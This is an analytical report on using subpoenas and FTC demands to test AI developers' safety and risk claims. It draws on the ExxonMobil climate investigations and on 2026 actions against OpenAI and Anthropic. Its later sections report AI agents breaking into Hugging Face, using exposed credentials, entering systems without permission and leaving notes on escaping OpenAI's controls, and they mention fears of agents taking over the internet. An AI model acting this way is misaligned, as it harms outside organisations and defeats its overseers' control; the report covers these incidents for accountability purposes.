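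The same pressure applies inside companies. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank in which Ford's own crash tests helped the plaintiffs. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages in 1981. An employer could wrongly conclude from the case that its engineers should report flaws by telephone to avoid leaving a written record.

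No one has measured how much AI developers hold back for this reason. The legal guidance shows that the incentive exists, and it probably affects AI companies too. But records can protect a company as well as harm it. Ford's problem was that it knew about the danger and sold the car anyway. A manufacturer that finds a fault, writes it down and fixes it has good evidence that it took care.

Investigators can penalise candour less by sending the same questions to every leading developer, including those that have issued no warnings and reported no incidents. The FTC's study orders would suit this. Investigators can also concentrate on assurances, which companies have reason to keep making because they help win customers. Neither step helps much if a company has stopped writing things down.

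Casper and colleagues would address that by making the records compulsory and letting courts compare one developer's safety documents with those of its peers. Sparse documentation would then count against a company in a lawsuit, so its safest legal course would be to investigate and document dangers at least as thoroughly as its competitors do. None of the seven jurisdictions in their 2025 comparison had given courts the power to make such comparisons.

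## A precedent: the investigations of what ExxonMobil knew about climate change

State attorneys general have already used compelled disclosure to find out whether ExxonMobil's public statements about the danger of climate change matched what its own experts thought. New York and Massachusetts won nearly every argument over whether they could demand the documents. New York then lost at trial, on a question very different from the one it had first investigated.

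### The reporting of 2015 and the two demands

In 2015 Inside Climate News, a non-profit news site, and journalists working with the Los Angeles Times published accounts of Exxon's internal climate research, which began in the 1970s. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Exxon Mobil Corporation vs. Attorney General* (2018), internal company documents purported to show that Exxon knew long before the general public that fossil fuels were warming the planet and that avoiding the consequences would mean burning far less of them. The documents also purported to show that Exxon did not tell the public and tried to undermine the evidence to protect the company's value.

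New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed Exxon that November. The subpoena covered the company's research and internal deliberations on climate change since 1977, its advertising on the subject and its support for outside organisations, according to *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Healey* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2018). Within about a year Exxon had handed over at least 1.4 million pages. Schneiderman said publicly that Exxon should welcome the investigation if it thought journalists had picked documents unfairly, because his office would see all of them and could put them in context.

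Maura Healey, the attorney general of Massachusetts, followed in April 2016 with a civil investigative demand under the state's consumer protection law. She wanted to know what Exxon knew about climate change, when it learned it, and what it told consumers and investors. Some of her requests asked for the supporting material for particular statements, including a 1982 paper on the greenhouse effect by Exxon researchers, a 2014 report to shareholders, and all public remarks about climate change since 2012 by the chief executive, Rex Tillerson.

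### The Massachusetts ruling

Exxon sued Healey in federal court in Texas on 15 June 2016, and the next day asked a Massachusetts court to set her demand aside. It later added Schneiderman to the federal case. It had also sued the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, who withdrew his subpoena.

The Massachusetts case reached the state's highest court, which upheld the demand in April 2018. Exxon mainly argued that Massachusetts had no authority over a company incorporated in New Jersey and run from Texas. The court disagreed, citing Exxon's right to approve advertising for more than 300 Exxon and Mobil petrol stations in the state. An advertisement can be literally true and still deceive people by leaving out something important. The court reasoned that to judge whether Exxon's advertising had done this about climate change, Healey "must first ascertain what Exxon knew about that topic."

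This reasoning makes a company's private knowledge relevant to an ordinary consumer case. It also answered Exxon's objection that documents from 1976 were irrelevant under a law with a four-year time limit. A company's knowledge does not expire after four years, so an old document is still evidence of what it knew when it ran a recent advertisement.

Exxon also objected to the burden of the demand. The judges rejected this objection because the company had already given New York much the same material. They also said that a demand may be broad and expensive to answer when the information is "peculiarly within the province" of the company that receives it. Healey needed only to believe that Exxon might have broken the law, not to have probable cause. Massachusetts has its own test for such demands, which is about as easy for the government to meet as the federal test in *Morton Salt*. In January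 2019, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Exxon's appeal.

### Exxon's claim that the states were punishing its opinions

Exxon argued in its federal lawsuit that the investigations were a pretext. In a proposed complaint, ExxonMobil (2018) accused the two attorneys general of an unlawful agreement "to impose their viewpoint on climate change". Such an agreement would violate the First Amendment, which forbids officials to use their powers to retaliate against people for protected speech.

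Exxon could point to some evidence that the investigations were politically motivated. In March 2016 Schneiderman and Healey appeared with former Vice President Al Gore at a press event called "AGs United for Clean Power", where Schneiderman attacked "morally vacant forces" in Washington. Climate campaigners had briefed the attorneys general that day, and someone in Schneiderman's office asked one of the briefers not to confirm to a reporter that he had been there. Earlier that year campaigners had met at the offices of the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had also paid for some of the journalism about Exxon. They discussed which legal actions had the best prospects of "getting discovery" and "creating scandal".

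Judge Valerie Caproni dismissed the case in March 2018, calling Exxon's allegations "extremely thin". In her view, Exxon had conflated Schneiderman's belief that climate change was real and that governments should act on it with his suspicion that Exxon had committed fraud. He could hold that belief and still honestly suspect fraud, which depended on whether Exxon's public statements differed from what it knew. To show bad faith, Exxon needed facts suggesting that the attorneys general did not believe their own suspicion. The campaigners' motives were not evidence of this, because someone who wants to expose a company's documents may also think that it lied. Caproni asked whether a maker of opioid painkillers could stop an investigation because the prosecutor had said that the public should have accurate information about opioids. Exxon's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the states could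 investigate fraud.

No higher federal court reviewed that reasoning. In *Exxon Mobil v. Healey* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided the appeal on other grounds. It held that the claim against New York was moot because the state had ended its investigation and lost its case against Exxon. The claim against Massachusetts failed because Exxon had argued, or could have argued, the same points in the state courts, which had found no bias that would disqualify Healey. Caproni's opinion is therefore a useful guide to how a judge may treat such a claim, but it does not bind other courts.

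Her reasoning also gives less support to an investigator who doesn't suspect a falsehood. Schneiderman could point to published documents that seemed to contradict Exxon's statements. An official would come closer to doing what Exxon alleged by demanding an AI developer's files only because it had forecast a catastrophe, with no sign that its staff believed otherwise. A retaliation claim has since arisen over the FTC's demands to AI developers.

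### What New York took to trial

New York's investigation changed direction in the autumn of 2016, when Schneiderman's office began asking about "stranded assets", meaning oil and gas reserves that future climate rules might make too expensive to extract. Exxon later told the federal court that the state had stopped investigating what the company had known about climate change. New York's 2018 lawsuit concerned what Exxon told investors, mostly between late 2013 and 2016, about how it planned for the cost of climate regulation. The case went to trial in October 2019 under a new attorney general, Letitia James.

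Exxon used two carbon costs in its planning. The first, the proxy cost of carbon, expressed everything governments might do to discourage fossil fuels, such as taxes, efficiency standards and support for renewable energy, as a single price per ton of carbon dioxide. Exxon published this figure, which for developed countries approached $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040. Its forecasters used it to estimate future demand for oil and gas, and from that the prices at which the company expected to sell them. The second, the greenhouse gas cost, was what a particular project might have to pay for its own emissions. Planners entered it as an expense in the project's budget. Exxon kept these figures, which were generally lower than the proxy cost, in an internal guide and told planners to replace them when they had better local information.

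The difference could be large. At $80 a ton, a plant that emits a million tons a year would pay $80 million a year. If the local government charged $30 a ton on only a fifth of those emissions, to use invented figures, the plant would pay $6 million. New York argued that Exxon had led investors to think it was budgeting for something like the larger amount, while planners for its projects in Alberta, Canada, used something much closer to the smaller one.

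The wording of Exxon's 2014 report, *Managing the Risks*, gave this theory some support. It described the proxy cost as an estimate of what government policies "could cost to our investment opportunities", and said that business units had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate". A reader skimming the report could take these for the same cost, and some Exxon employees had used the term "GHG proxy costs".

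In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), Justice Barry Ostrager of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, rejected the theory after a 12-day trial with 18 witnesses. He found that Exxon's publications treated the two costs as separate, and that nothing Exxon had said about them was both misleading and important to a reasonable investor. He thought no such investor would rely on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away for projects that Exxon had not identified.

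The state had little evidence that anybody had cared. It had told the court that it would call investors whom Exxon had misled, but none testified. It presented evidence from only one market analyst, Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, who had read the 2014 reports about a year after they came out and did not recall learning anything new. An accounting expert for the state pointed to a fall in Exxon's share price in January 2016, after a newspaper reported that California was investigating the company. Exxon's expert replied that the article was about climate science, not the two costs, and that it was circular to treat a fall caused by news of an investigation as evidence of wrongdoing.

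The Los Angeles Times (2019) called the result "a striking rejection" of the state's claim. But the decision does not clear Exxon of journalists' 2015 accusation that it deceived the public about global warming, because New York did not ask Ostrager to rule on that. He wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case," and Exxon did not dispute at trial that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change.

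The trial also did not directly test whether Exxon believed its own statements. Before closing arguments ended, New York dropped two fraud claims that would have required proof of intent. Its remaining claims relied on securities and business-fraud laws that do not require such proof. Ostrager nevertheless heard ten current and former Exxon employees and believed all of them. The documents and testimony did reveal the basis of Exxon's statements in great detail, and scores of internal models and memoranda became public. But this evidence showed how Exxon budgets for carbon rules, while a subpoena four years earlier had been about what its scientists knew in 1977.

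Massachusetts sued Exxon under the state's consumer protection law on the third day of testimony in the New York trial. The Massachusetts case was still pending when the Second Circuit ruled in March 2022.

### Checking Exxon's projections against the temperature record

The best-known answer to the original question came from academics. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in Science in January 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected all 16 available projections of global temperature that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists had modelled many of these themselves and taken others from outside research. Supran and his colleagues digitised the curves and compared the warming each predicted with the warming later measured. They made a second comparison that allowed for differences between assumed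 and actual carbon dioxide levels.

Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matches the projections university and government scientists published at the time. Supran and his colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. The projections Exxon's own scientists modelled averaged about 72%. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

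The study drew on 32 internal documents in public collections from Inside Climate News, a research group called the Climate Investigations Center and ExxonMobil itself, and on 72 scientific papers that Exxon's scientists had written or co-written, none of which came from the subpoenas. New York's subpoenas did produce other relevant material. In September 2023 the Wall Street Journal described internal documents from the state's investigation in which executives discussed how to play down concern about warming. But the state had not based its case at trial on them, and it had agreed that once the case was over it would return or destroy documents that Exxon had marked as confidential.

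Exxon's researchers published some of their projections in journals that anyone could read, which complicates the idea that the company kept a secret. Exxon told the federal court that its research had been full of uncertainties and in line with that of leading institutions. The study by Supran and his colleagues supports the second claim. Caproni had already observed that this claim helped the states more than Exxon, because the states suspected the company of agreeing with mainstream science internally while suggesting otherwise to the public. Supran and his colleagues found that contradiction when they compared the projections with Exxon's public statements. For example, the company had publicly dismissed climate models as too unreliable to act on, although its own models were performing well.

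### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Exxon's critics accused it of playing down a risk that its own scientists accepted. AI developers are accused of exaggerating risk as well as playing it down. Newport and Kayser-Bril think they exaggerate the danger for commercial or political advantage, while Khan suspects that they knew more about their agents' misbehaviour than they admitted. Coxon's claim that senior staff are more frightened in private than in public most resembles the accusation against Exxon. An investigator could test these views by comparing private documents with public statements, as Healey proposed to do. Internal estimates of risk that were lower than the public statements suggested would support Newport, while higher ones would support Coxon.

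New York lost because it could not show that Exxon's statements mattered to reasonable investors, even though Exxon was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and had published specific dollar figures. Showing this would be harder in a case accusing an AI developer of exaggerating risk. A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is vaguer than Exxon's figures, and it is hard to identify a customer or investor who lost money by believing it. A case about assurances on safeguards would be easier, because a business may well have bought a product because of one.

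No one could repeat the Science study for extinction forecasts, either. Exxon's scientists predicted global temperature, which many independent groups measure every year, so their projections became easier to judge over time, whether or not the company cooperated. There are no such measurements for checking a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If humanity survives the decade, a forecaster who put the chance at 10% and one who put it at 1% can both fairly say that they had considered survival the most likely outcome.

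Within a few months, testers could score a narrower forecast, such as how well a developer's next model will break into computers, but only with the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. In Exxon's case, the temperature record was public, and outside scientists had reached much the same projections without seeing the company's files.

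## The Federal Trade Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about their safety incidents. Most news reports called the demands subpoenas. They are part of an investigation that Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

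### What the Commission has confirmed

The Commission says little about open investigations, so the fullest account of the demands comes from a source Axios did not name. Citing that source, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the agency planned to make top executives testify about their products and would later send demands to other AI organisations.

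An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations but declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI said that it would "engage constructively with the FTC", while Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the first reports. Anthropic later confirmed more in the prospectus for its planned share sale, which describes a demand for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). The prospectus is better evidence of what the FTC asked about than an anonymous remark, because a company can owe investors compensation for a false statement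 in a prospectus.

The FTC's investigation began before the demands. The agency opened it in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told Reuters that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the break-in made the matter more urgent. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also report that the investigation began before OpenAI's model went rogue. The original suspicion presumably concerned something other than the break-in. The agency's stated purpose is too broad to show what it was, because it covers both possible deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, as ABC News reported.

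The official who spoke to Reuters said METR would be among the recipients of the demands. METR's files on Anthropic's incidents would let the FTC compare the company's account with that of an outsider who has read the transcripts. But developers may be less willing to give evaluators access if a government agency can later obtain what they learned.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. This time a spokesperson confirmed the demand publicly and said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, without naming them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. By early December, the investigation had led to no publicly reported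 complaint or settlement.

If Axios's source described the demands accurately, they mainly test the companies' assurances. With marketing materials and records of incidents and safeguards, the FTC could compare what a company told customers with what the company had found. Nothing in the description suggests that the FTC asked for the reasoning behind forecasts of extinction, though its lawyers could raise the subject when they question executives.

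### From a demand to a court order

Section 20 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 57b-1) governs these demands. A commissioner may sign one only if the Commission has passed a resolution authorising compulsory demands on the subject. In November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 for a resolution covering products and services that use AI or claim to. It lasts ten years, during which a single commissioner can approve a new demand in this field without another vote. Each demand must set a deadline for handing over the documents and describe them clearly enough for the company to identify them.

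A company that receives an FTC demand has little time to object. Its lawyers must meet agency staff within 14 days. It must file any petition asking the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand within 20 days, or by the date the documents are due if that is sooner. If OpenAI and Anthropic received their demands on 14 October, these deadlines fell on 28 October and 3 November unless staff extended them. The Commission aims to rule within 40 days, so a petition filed on 3 November should get a ruling by 13 December. The Commission considers only objections that the company has already raised with staff, who can agree to accept fewer documents.

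Petitions are public except for confidential passages, so a company that contests a demand has to reveal at least roughly what the agency is asking about. That gives a developer preparing to sell shares a reason to negotiate quietly instead.

If a company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the judge applies the lenient test from *Morton Salt*. In a June interview with MLex (2026), Ferguson said that companies sometimes "trickle stuff along" or ignore the agency, and that going to court over a demand is expensive. If he already had enough evidence to accuse a company of breaking the law, he would sue it at once rather than enforce the demand: "I don't care if you haven't responded to the CID." He was more inclined to settle with companies he thought had answered honestly.

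This threat is serious when the agency can prove its case with evidence from outside the company. Hugging Face's records of the intrusion might be enough for a complaint about what OpenAI's agents did. But the FTC would still need OpenAI's files to show what the company had tested beforehand or what its staff expected.

Ferguson also complained of "pretty specious privilege claims". In the FTC's case over how Amazon enrolled people in Prime, the agency asked a judge in May 2025 to punish the company for wrongly withholding documents as privileged. The judge gave the FTC 90 days to investigate those documents and barred Amazon from using them to help its own case. A developer that withheld its incident reviews merely because lawyers had received copies would run the same risk.

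The public sees very little of what a company gives the FTC. The material is exempt from freedom of information requests, and other law enforcement agencies can get it only if they agree to keep it confidential. The FTC may use the documents in a lawsuit, but if it closes an investigation without suing, outsiders may never learn what it found.

An earlier investigation of OpenAI, begun while Khan was chair, shows how much of an FTC inquiry can stay hidden. The public knows what the FTC asked only because the Washington Post published the 20-page demand in July 2023. The agency was looking into OpenAI's privacy and data security, and into harm to people about whom ChatGPT had made false statements. Its many requests included a list of the times OpenAI had held back a language model because of safety risks, which would be good evidence of whether the company acts on its fears. OpenAI's chief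 executive, Sam Altman, complained about the leak but promised to cooperate. The company may well have supplied the list, but over the next two years the FTC announced no complaint or settlement that might have revealed it.

### Deception law applied to an assurance

The FTC Act bans deceptive practices without defining them, and the working definition comes from the Commission's 1983 policy statement. The misleading statement or omission must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do, but the agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

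In its post of 30 July, Anthropic assured readers that the protections on its publicly available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". Anthropic stated this outright, so the FTC would not have to argue about an implied meaning, but it would have to show that the company was speaking to customers. The sentence appeared in a report on accidents, not an advertisement, and Anthropic could say that it was contributing to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising.

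Nike made a similar argument about letters and press releases denying that its suppliers mistreated workers. California's highest court rejected it in 2002, reasoning that Nike was making factual statements about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. Anthropic's sentence is about its own products, so it looks more like advertising than Nike's statements did.

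Whether the sentence was likely to mislead depends on how its intended readers would understand it. A business that runs Claude agents might reasonably take "protections" to mean those on the product it uses. Anthropic found in its September tests that the safeguard in its coding product would have missed one of the three main incidents. A customer relying on that safeguard could therefore have been misled, even though the sentence was true of the filters on a released model.

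Materiality would be less of an obstacle for the FTC than it was for New York, which lost its case against Exxon on that issue. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. Anthropic could try to rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that customers chose Claude for other reasons, but the FTC would not have to start by finding a customer who had relied on the sentence.

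The rule on evidence is the most useful to an investigator. It requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The Commission announced the rule in 1972 in a case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment sold by Pfizer. The amount of evidence needed depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider enough. If a company claims that software would have stopped a break-in, experts would probably want someone to replay the recorded runs with the protections switched on.

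Anthropic's July post mentioned no such test. The September results could not have been the basis for a sentence published six weeks earlier, though the FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether a case is worth bringing. A request for everything Anthropic had on 30 July to support the sentence would therefore directly address the legal question. If the company had tested the filters and not mentioned it, the test records would clear it on this point. If it had only assumed they would work, it could have broken the rule even if the assumption turned out to be right.

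The FTC has brought cases like this against smaller AI companies. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of overstating how well its AI-based scanners detected weapons in schools. According to the complaint, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone later used to stab a student. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of lacking evidence for its claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. A test found the detector was 53% accurate on general text. Both companies settled. Such settlements usually forbid further unsupported claims, and the company is fined only if it breaks the agreement. For Anthropic or OpenAI, having to keep evidence for every safety claim might matter more than a fine.

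### Why a forecast fits less well

Hubinger's forecast that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade would be a poor basis for a deception case. He called it a personal view and posted it during a public argument, so a court would probably treat it as fully protected speech. Anthropic's prospectus has the advantage of being the company's own statement. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the prospectus addresses investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, not the FTC, polices what companies tell them.

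An opinion can still be deceptive. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC can act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion, misrepresents its basis, or leads people to take it for a fact. Sincerity would therefore be central to a case about an opinion, though it hardly matters to a case about safeguards. If executives told customers that the risk was 10% but privately thought it negligible, emails showing this would be strong evidence. No such emails are public, and Coxon describes senior staff as more worried in private than in public.

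The agency would also have to explain how the forecast affects what people buy. Critics who call the warnings marketing think a product that could end the world sounds powerful. That may attract some customers, but it would put others off. The presumption that express claims are material makes sense for statements designed to sell something, but it is much less convincing for a prediction that the seller's industry may kill people, including its customers.

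A reasonable basis is even harder to define. Engineers can agree on how to test a filter, but nobody has an accepted method for showing that the chance of extinction is 10% rather than 1%. The FTC could more easily challenge a factual claim made to support the forecast. If a company told customers that its forecast was based on experiments, the FTC could learn from the company's files whether it had done them.

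The FTC can also act against unfair practices, regardless of what the company said. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, the Commission reasoned that a practice could qualify when the possible injury was large even if its probability was low. On that reading, a developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk would be direct evidence against the developer. A federal appeals court in Atlanta doubted that "likely" could cover something improbable, and suspended the Commission's order. In 2018 it threw out the order for being too vague, without settling what "likely" means. To bring an unfairness case based on a 10% chance of extinction, the FTC would have to argue again that "likely" can cover improbable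 injuries.

### Study orders

The FTC can avoid most of these difficulties by asking its questions under Section 6(b) of the Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)), which lets it study an industry. It has used this power on AI companies twice.

On 25 January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about the large cloud companies' multibillion-dollar partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had 45 days to hand over the agreements and their own analyses of competition, and to explain why they had made the agreements, what rights the investors had to oversee the developers, and how the partnerships affected decisions such as when to release a product. The FTC published a staff report on 17 January 2025, which explained, among other things, that the developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

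The FTC's orders of September 2025 were more closely related to safety. The agency sent them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, whose chatbots can act as companions, and again gave the companies 45 days to respond. It asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, how they reduced it, how they made money from users' engagement, and what they told users and parents about the risks. The answers would let the agency compare a company's assurances to parents with its testing. The FTC published its questions immediately but set no date for reporting the answers.

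A study of catastrophic-risk claims could follow the same pattern. The FTC usually sends study orders to at most nine companies, because a federal law on paperwork requires White House clearance for identical questions to ten or more. Nine would be enough to cover the leading American developers. Each could have to answer questions such as these under oath:

- Which public statements since January 2025 by the company or its senior executives gave a probability or date for an AI catastrophe, who approved them, and what analysis did they rely on?
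- Has anyone at the company estimated the risk of losing control of its models for use in planning? If so, by what method, and how did the estimate change after the incidents of summer 2026?
- For each public claim that a safeguard works, what test supported it, on what date, on which products, and how often did the safeguard fail?
- How many cases has the company found in which a model acted outside its permissions, what share of its records did it search, and how did it search them?
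- When has the company delayed training or release for safety reasons, for how long, and what did its competitors do?

The question about searching matters because a count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the company looked. Anthropic found its fourth incident only after it discovered transcripts that its July review had missed. A competitor that reports no incidents might have safer models, or it might have searched very little. Common definitions would make the companies' answers comparable, which is hard to achieve when each company chooses what to publish.

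A company could truthfully answer that it had never estimated the risk, which would be worth knowing if its executives quote probabilities in interviews. The FTC could also learn from the answers whether a company's forecasts had changed with new evidence. It could not learn from them whether a forecast was correct, and it would need technical staff to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

The public would learn less than the FTC, which would have to leave confidential commercial information out of its report. The report might reveal, without naming the companies, that four of them had no written estimate. At the pace of the partnership study, orders sent in December 2026 would not produce a report until late 2027, after the period in which Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. The FTC could publish interim findings, since nothing in the Act makes it wait for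 a complete report.

A company that missed the deadline would at first face a penalty of only a few hundred dollars a day, which is trivial for a developer of this size, so the real sanction is a court order. Companies would also be wary of answering candidly, because the FTC can use what it learns in a study to open an enforcement case. When the Commission approved the chatbot orders, Commissioner Mark Meador said it should not hesitate to act if further inquiries showed violations.

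### Objections about authority and independence

Republicans objected to the 2023 demand to OpenAI for reasons that apply equally to the new ones. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Khan that year that the FTC was overreaching. At a House hearing in July 2023, Representative Dan Bishop of North Carolina asked her what authority the agency had over false statements about people, since libel is mostly governed by state law. Khan replied that the agency was concerned with substantial injury to people, which could take many forms.

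Her answer illustrates the danger Cruz saw. Almost anything an AI system does can injure someone, so an agency that bases its questions on possible injury can justify asking about nearly everything. Ferguson seemed to accept a limit in April 2026, when he told lawmakers that the FTC should use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Six months later he was investigating security incidents at two leading developers. Asking whether they misled customers about safeguards stays within the limit he described, but asking whether frontier AI is too dangerous to build would exceed it.

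Khan now has a different objection, telling ABC viewers to take reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because Ferguson had said plainly that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. Until recently, a president could legally dismiss commissioners only for cause, which gave them some protection from such control. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming cause, and the Supreme Court later ruled for him in Slaughter's case. Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* concluded that commissioners "no longer serve at a remove from presidential authority". Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI.

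Political control could weaken the investigation or make it harsher. Trump dismisses fears about AI as a hoax, but according to Reuters he also thinks current law lets the government act against developers whose products do damage. An agency that answers to him could drop the matter once the companies pleased him, or pursue a company he dislikes. The companies' files would contain the same evidence either way, but FTC officials choose which files to request and which to quote in a complaint, and outsiders who cannot see the rest would have to trust that choice.

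Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company may face "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its positions on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is a business risk disclosure, not a legal claim, but a company could base a legal claim on similar facts.

### The Media Matters case

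In August 2025, Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, persuaded a federal judge on these grounds to block an FTC demand. The group had reported in 2023 that advertisements on X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, and several large companies stopped advertising there. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters for an inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally coordinated boycotts. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025) quotes her finding of "retaliatory animus".

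An appeals court in Washington had made her decision easier that May, when it ruled on the Texas attorney general's demand to Media Matters. It held that a retaliatory demand can harm a speaker before any court enforces it, because the speaker may publish less for fear of further trouble. A company with a strong retaliation claim can therefore challenge a demand without waiting for the FTC to sue over the documents.

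The FTC appealed Sooknanan's order, and in October 2025 the appeals court declined to suspend it during the appeal. The same court has since heard a related case from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm it suffered from an FTC investigation and from a merger settlement in the advertising industry. The court's ruling could make claims like NewsGuard's easier or harder to bring.

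Anthropic would have some evidence for a retaliation claim. Asking the government for a law is protected speech, and in September Ferguson publicly doubted the sincerity of AI companies that were asking for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the FTC sent a similar demand to OpenAI on the same day, and both companies had admitted that their models broke into other organisations' computers. The agency could plausibly say that it would have investigated them even if neither had mentioned extinction.

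If the FTC demanded the basis for an extinction forecast, it could not point to any reason for asking other than the forecast itself. Every deception case begins with something a company said, but the FTC normally also has a customer to protect and some reason to think the statement misleading. If it had only the chairman's doubt that the companies meant what they said, a judge could find the demand hard to distinguish from punishment for an opinion.

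## Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI on 20 August 2026, nearly eight weeks before the FTC sent its demands. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to produce documents, is public, whereas the FTC's questions are known mainly from an anonymous source. Marshall issued the subpoena under section 8-19-9 of the Alabama Code, as part of an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. OpenAI had until 10 a.m. on 14 September to answer sixteen requests, most of them about how its models broke into Hugging Face and what its staff knew beforehand.

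### The letter from 15 attorneys general

The subpoena grew out of a 3 August letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, all Republicans and Marshall among them. They told him to preserve 11 categories of records and to make sure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing. They also told him to stop evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until OpenAI could show that it ran them safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to hand over anything, but the attorneys general warned that courts can punish a company for destroying evidence.

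OpenAI uses those evaluations to measure how well a model can hack when its safeguards are off, and they are one of the few sources of evidence about the danger that worried the attorneys general. If a developer stopped running them, it would know less about its next model, and so would any regulator that later asked for the results. But in July the test itself caused the harm, and the letter left OpenAI free to resume testing once it had a secure place to do it.

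Marshall's office reused much of the letter. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* counted six requests that repeat it almost word for word. Request 4 has no verb, apparently because the drafters copied it from the list of records to preserve. Request 13 quotes a Reuters story, based on unnamed insiders, about an agent that left notes explaining how later agents could escape OpenAI's controls. The state was therefore using its legal power to check a news report.

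### The sixteen requests

| Subject | Requests | What Alabama wants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of the July intrusion | 1–7 and 10 | The people involved, the systems the models used, all records of the intrusion and its discovery, the safety measures in place, all materials on the unreleased model, and evidence of the damage |
| Other incidents | 11, 12, 13 and 15 | Records of other cases in which models used exposed credentials, entered systems without permission or left notes for future versions of themselves |
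| Policies and testing practice | 14 and 16 | Rules and oversight meant to keep evaluations safe, concerns that these were missing, and all evaluations that push models towards advanced hacking |
| Internal dissent | 8 and 9 | Everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and the related documents |

The subpoena's definitions make its requests broader than they look. "OpenAI" means six named companies, including the non-profit foundation, and their board members, employees and affiliates, so the requests cover papers that went to the board. Documents "relating to" a subject include whatever OpenAI relied on in reaching any conclusion, estimate or belief about it. Request 2, for all documents relating to the July intrusion, therefore covers the basis for everything OpenAI has said about the intrusion. OpenAI must also supply earlier drafts, and if it has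 nothing that answers a request, it must say so in writing.

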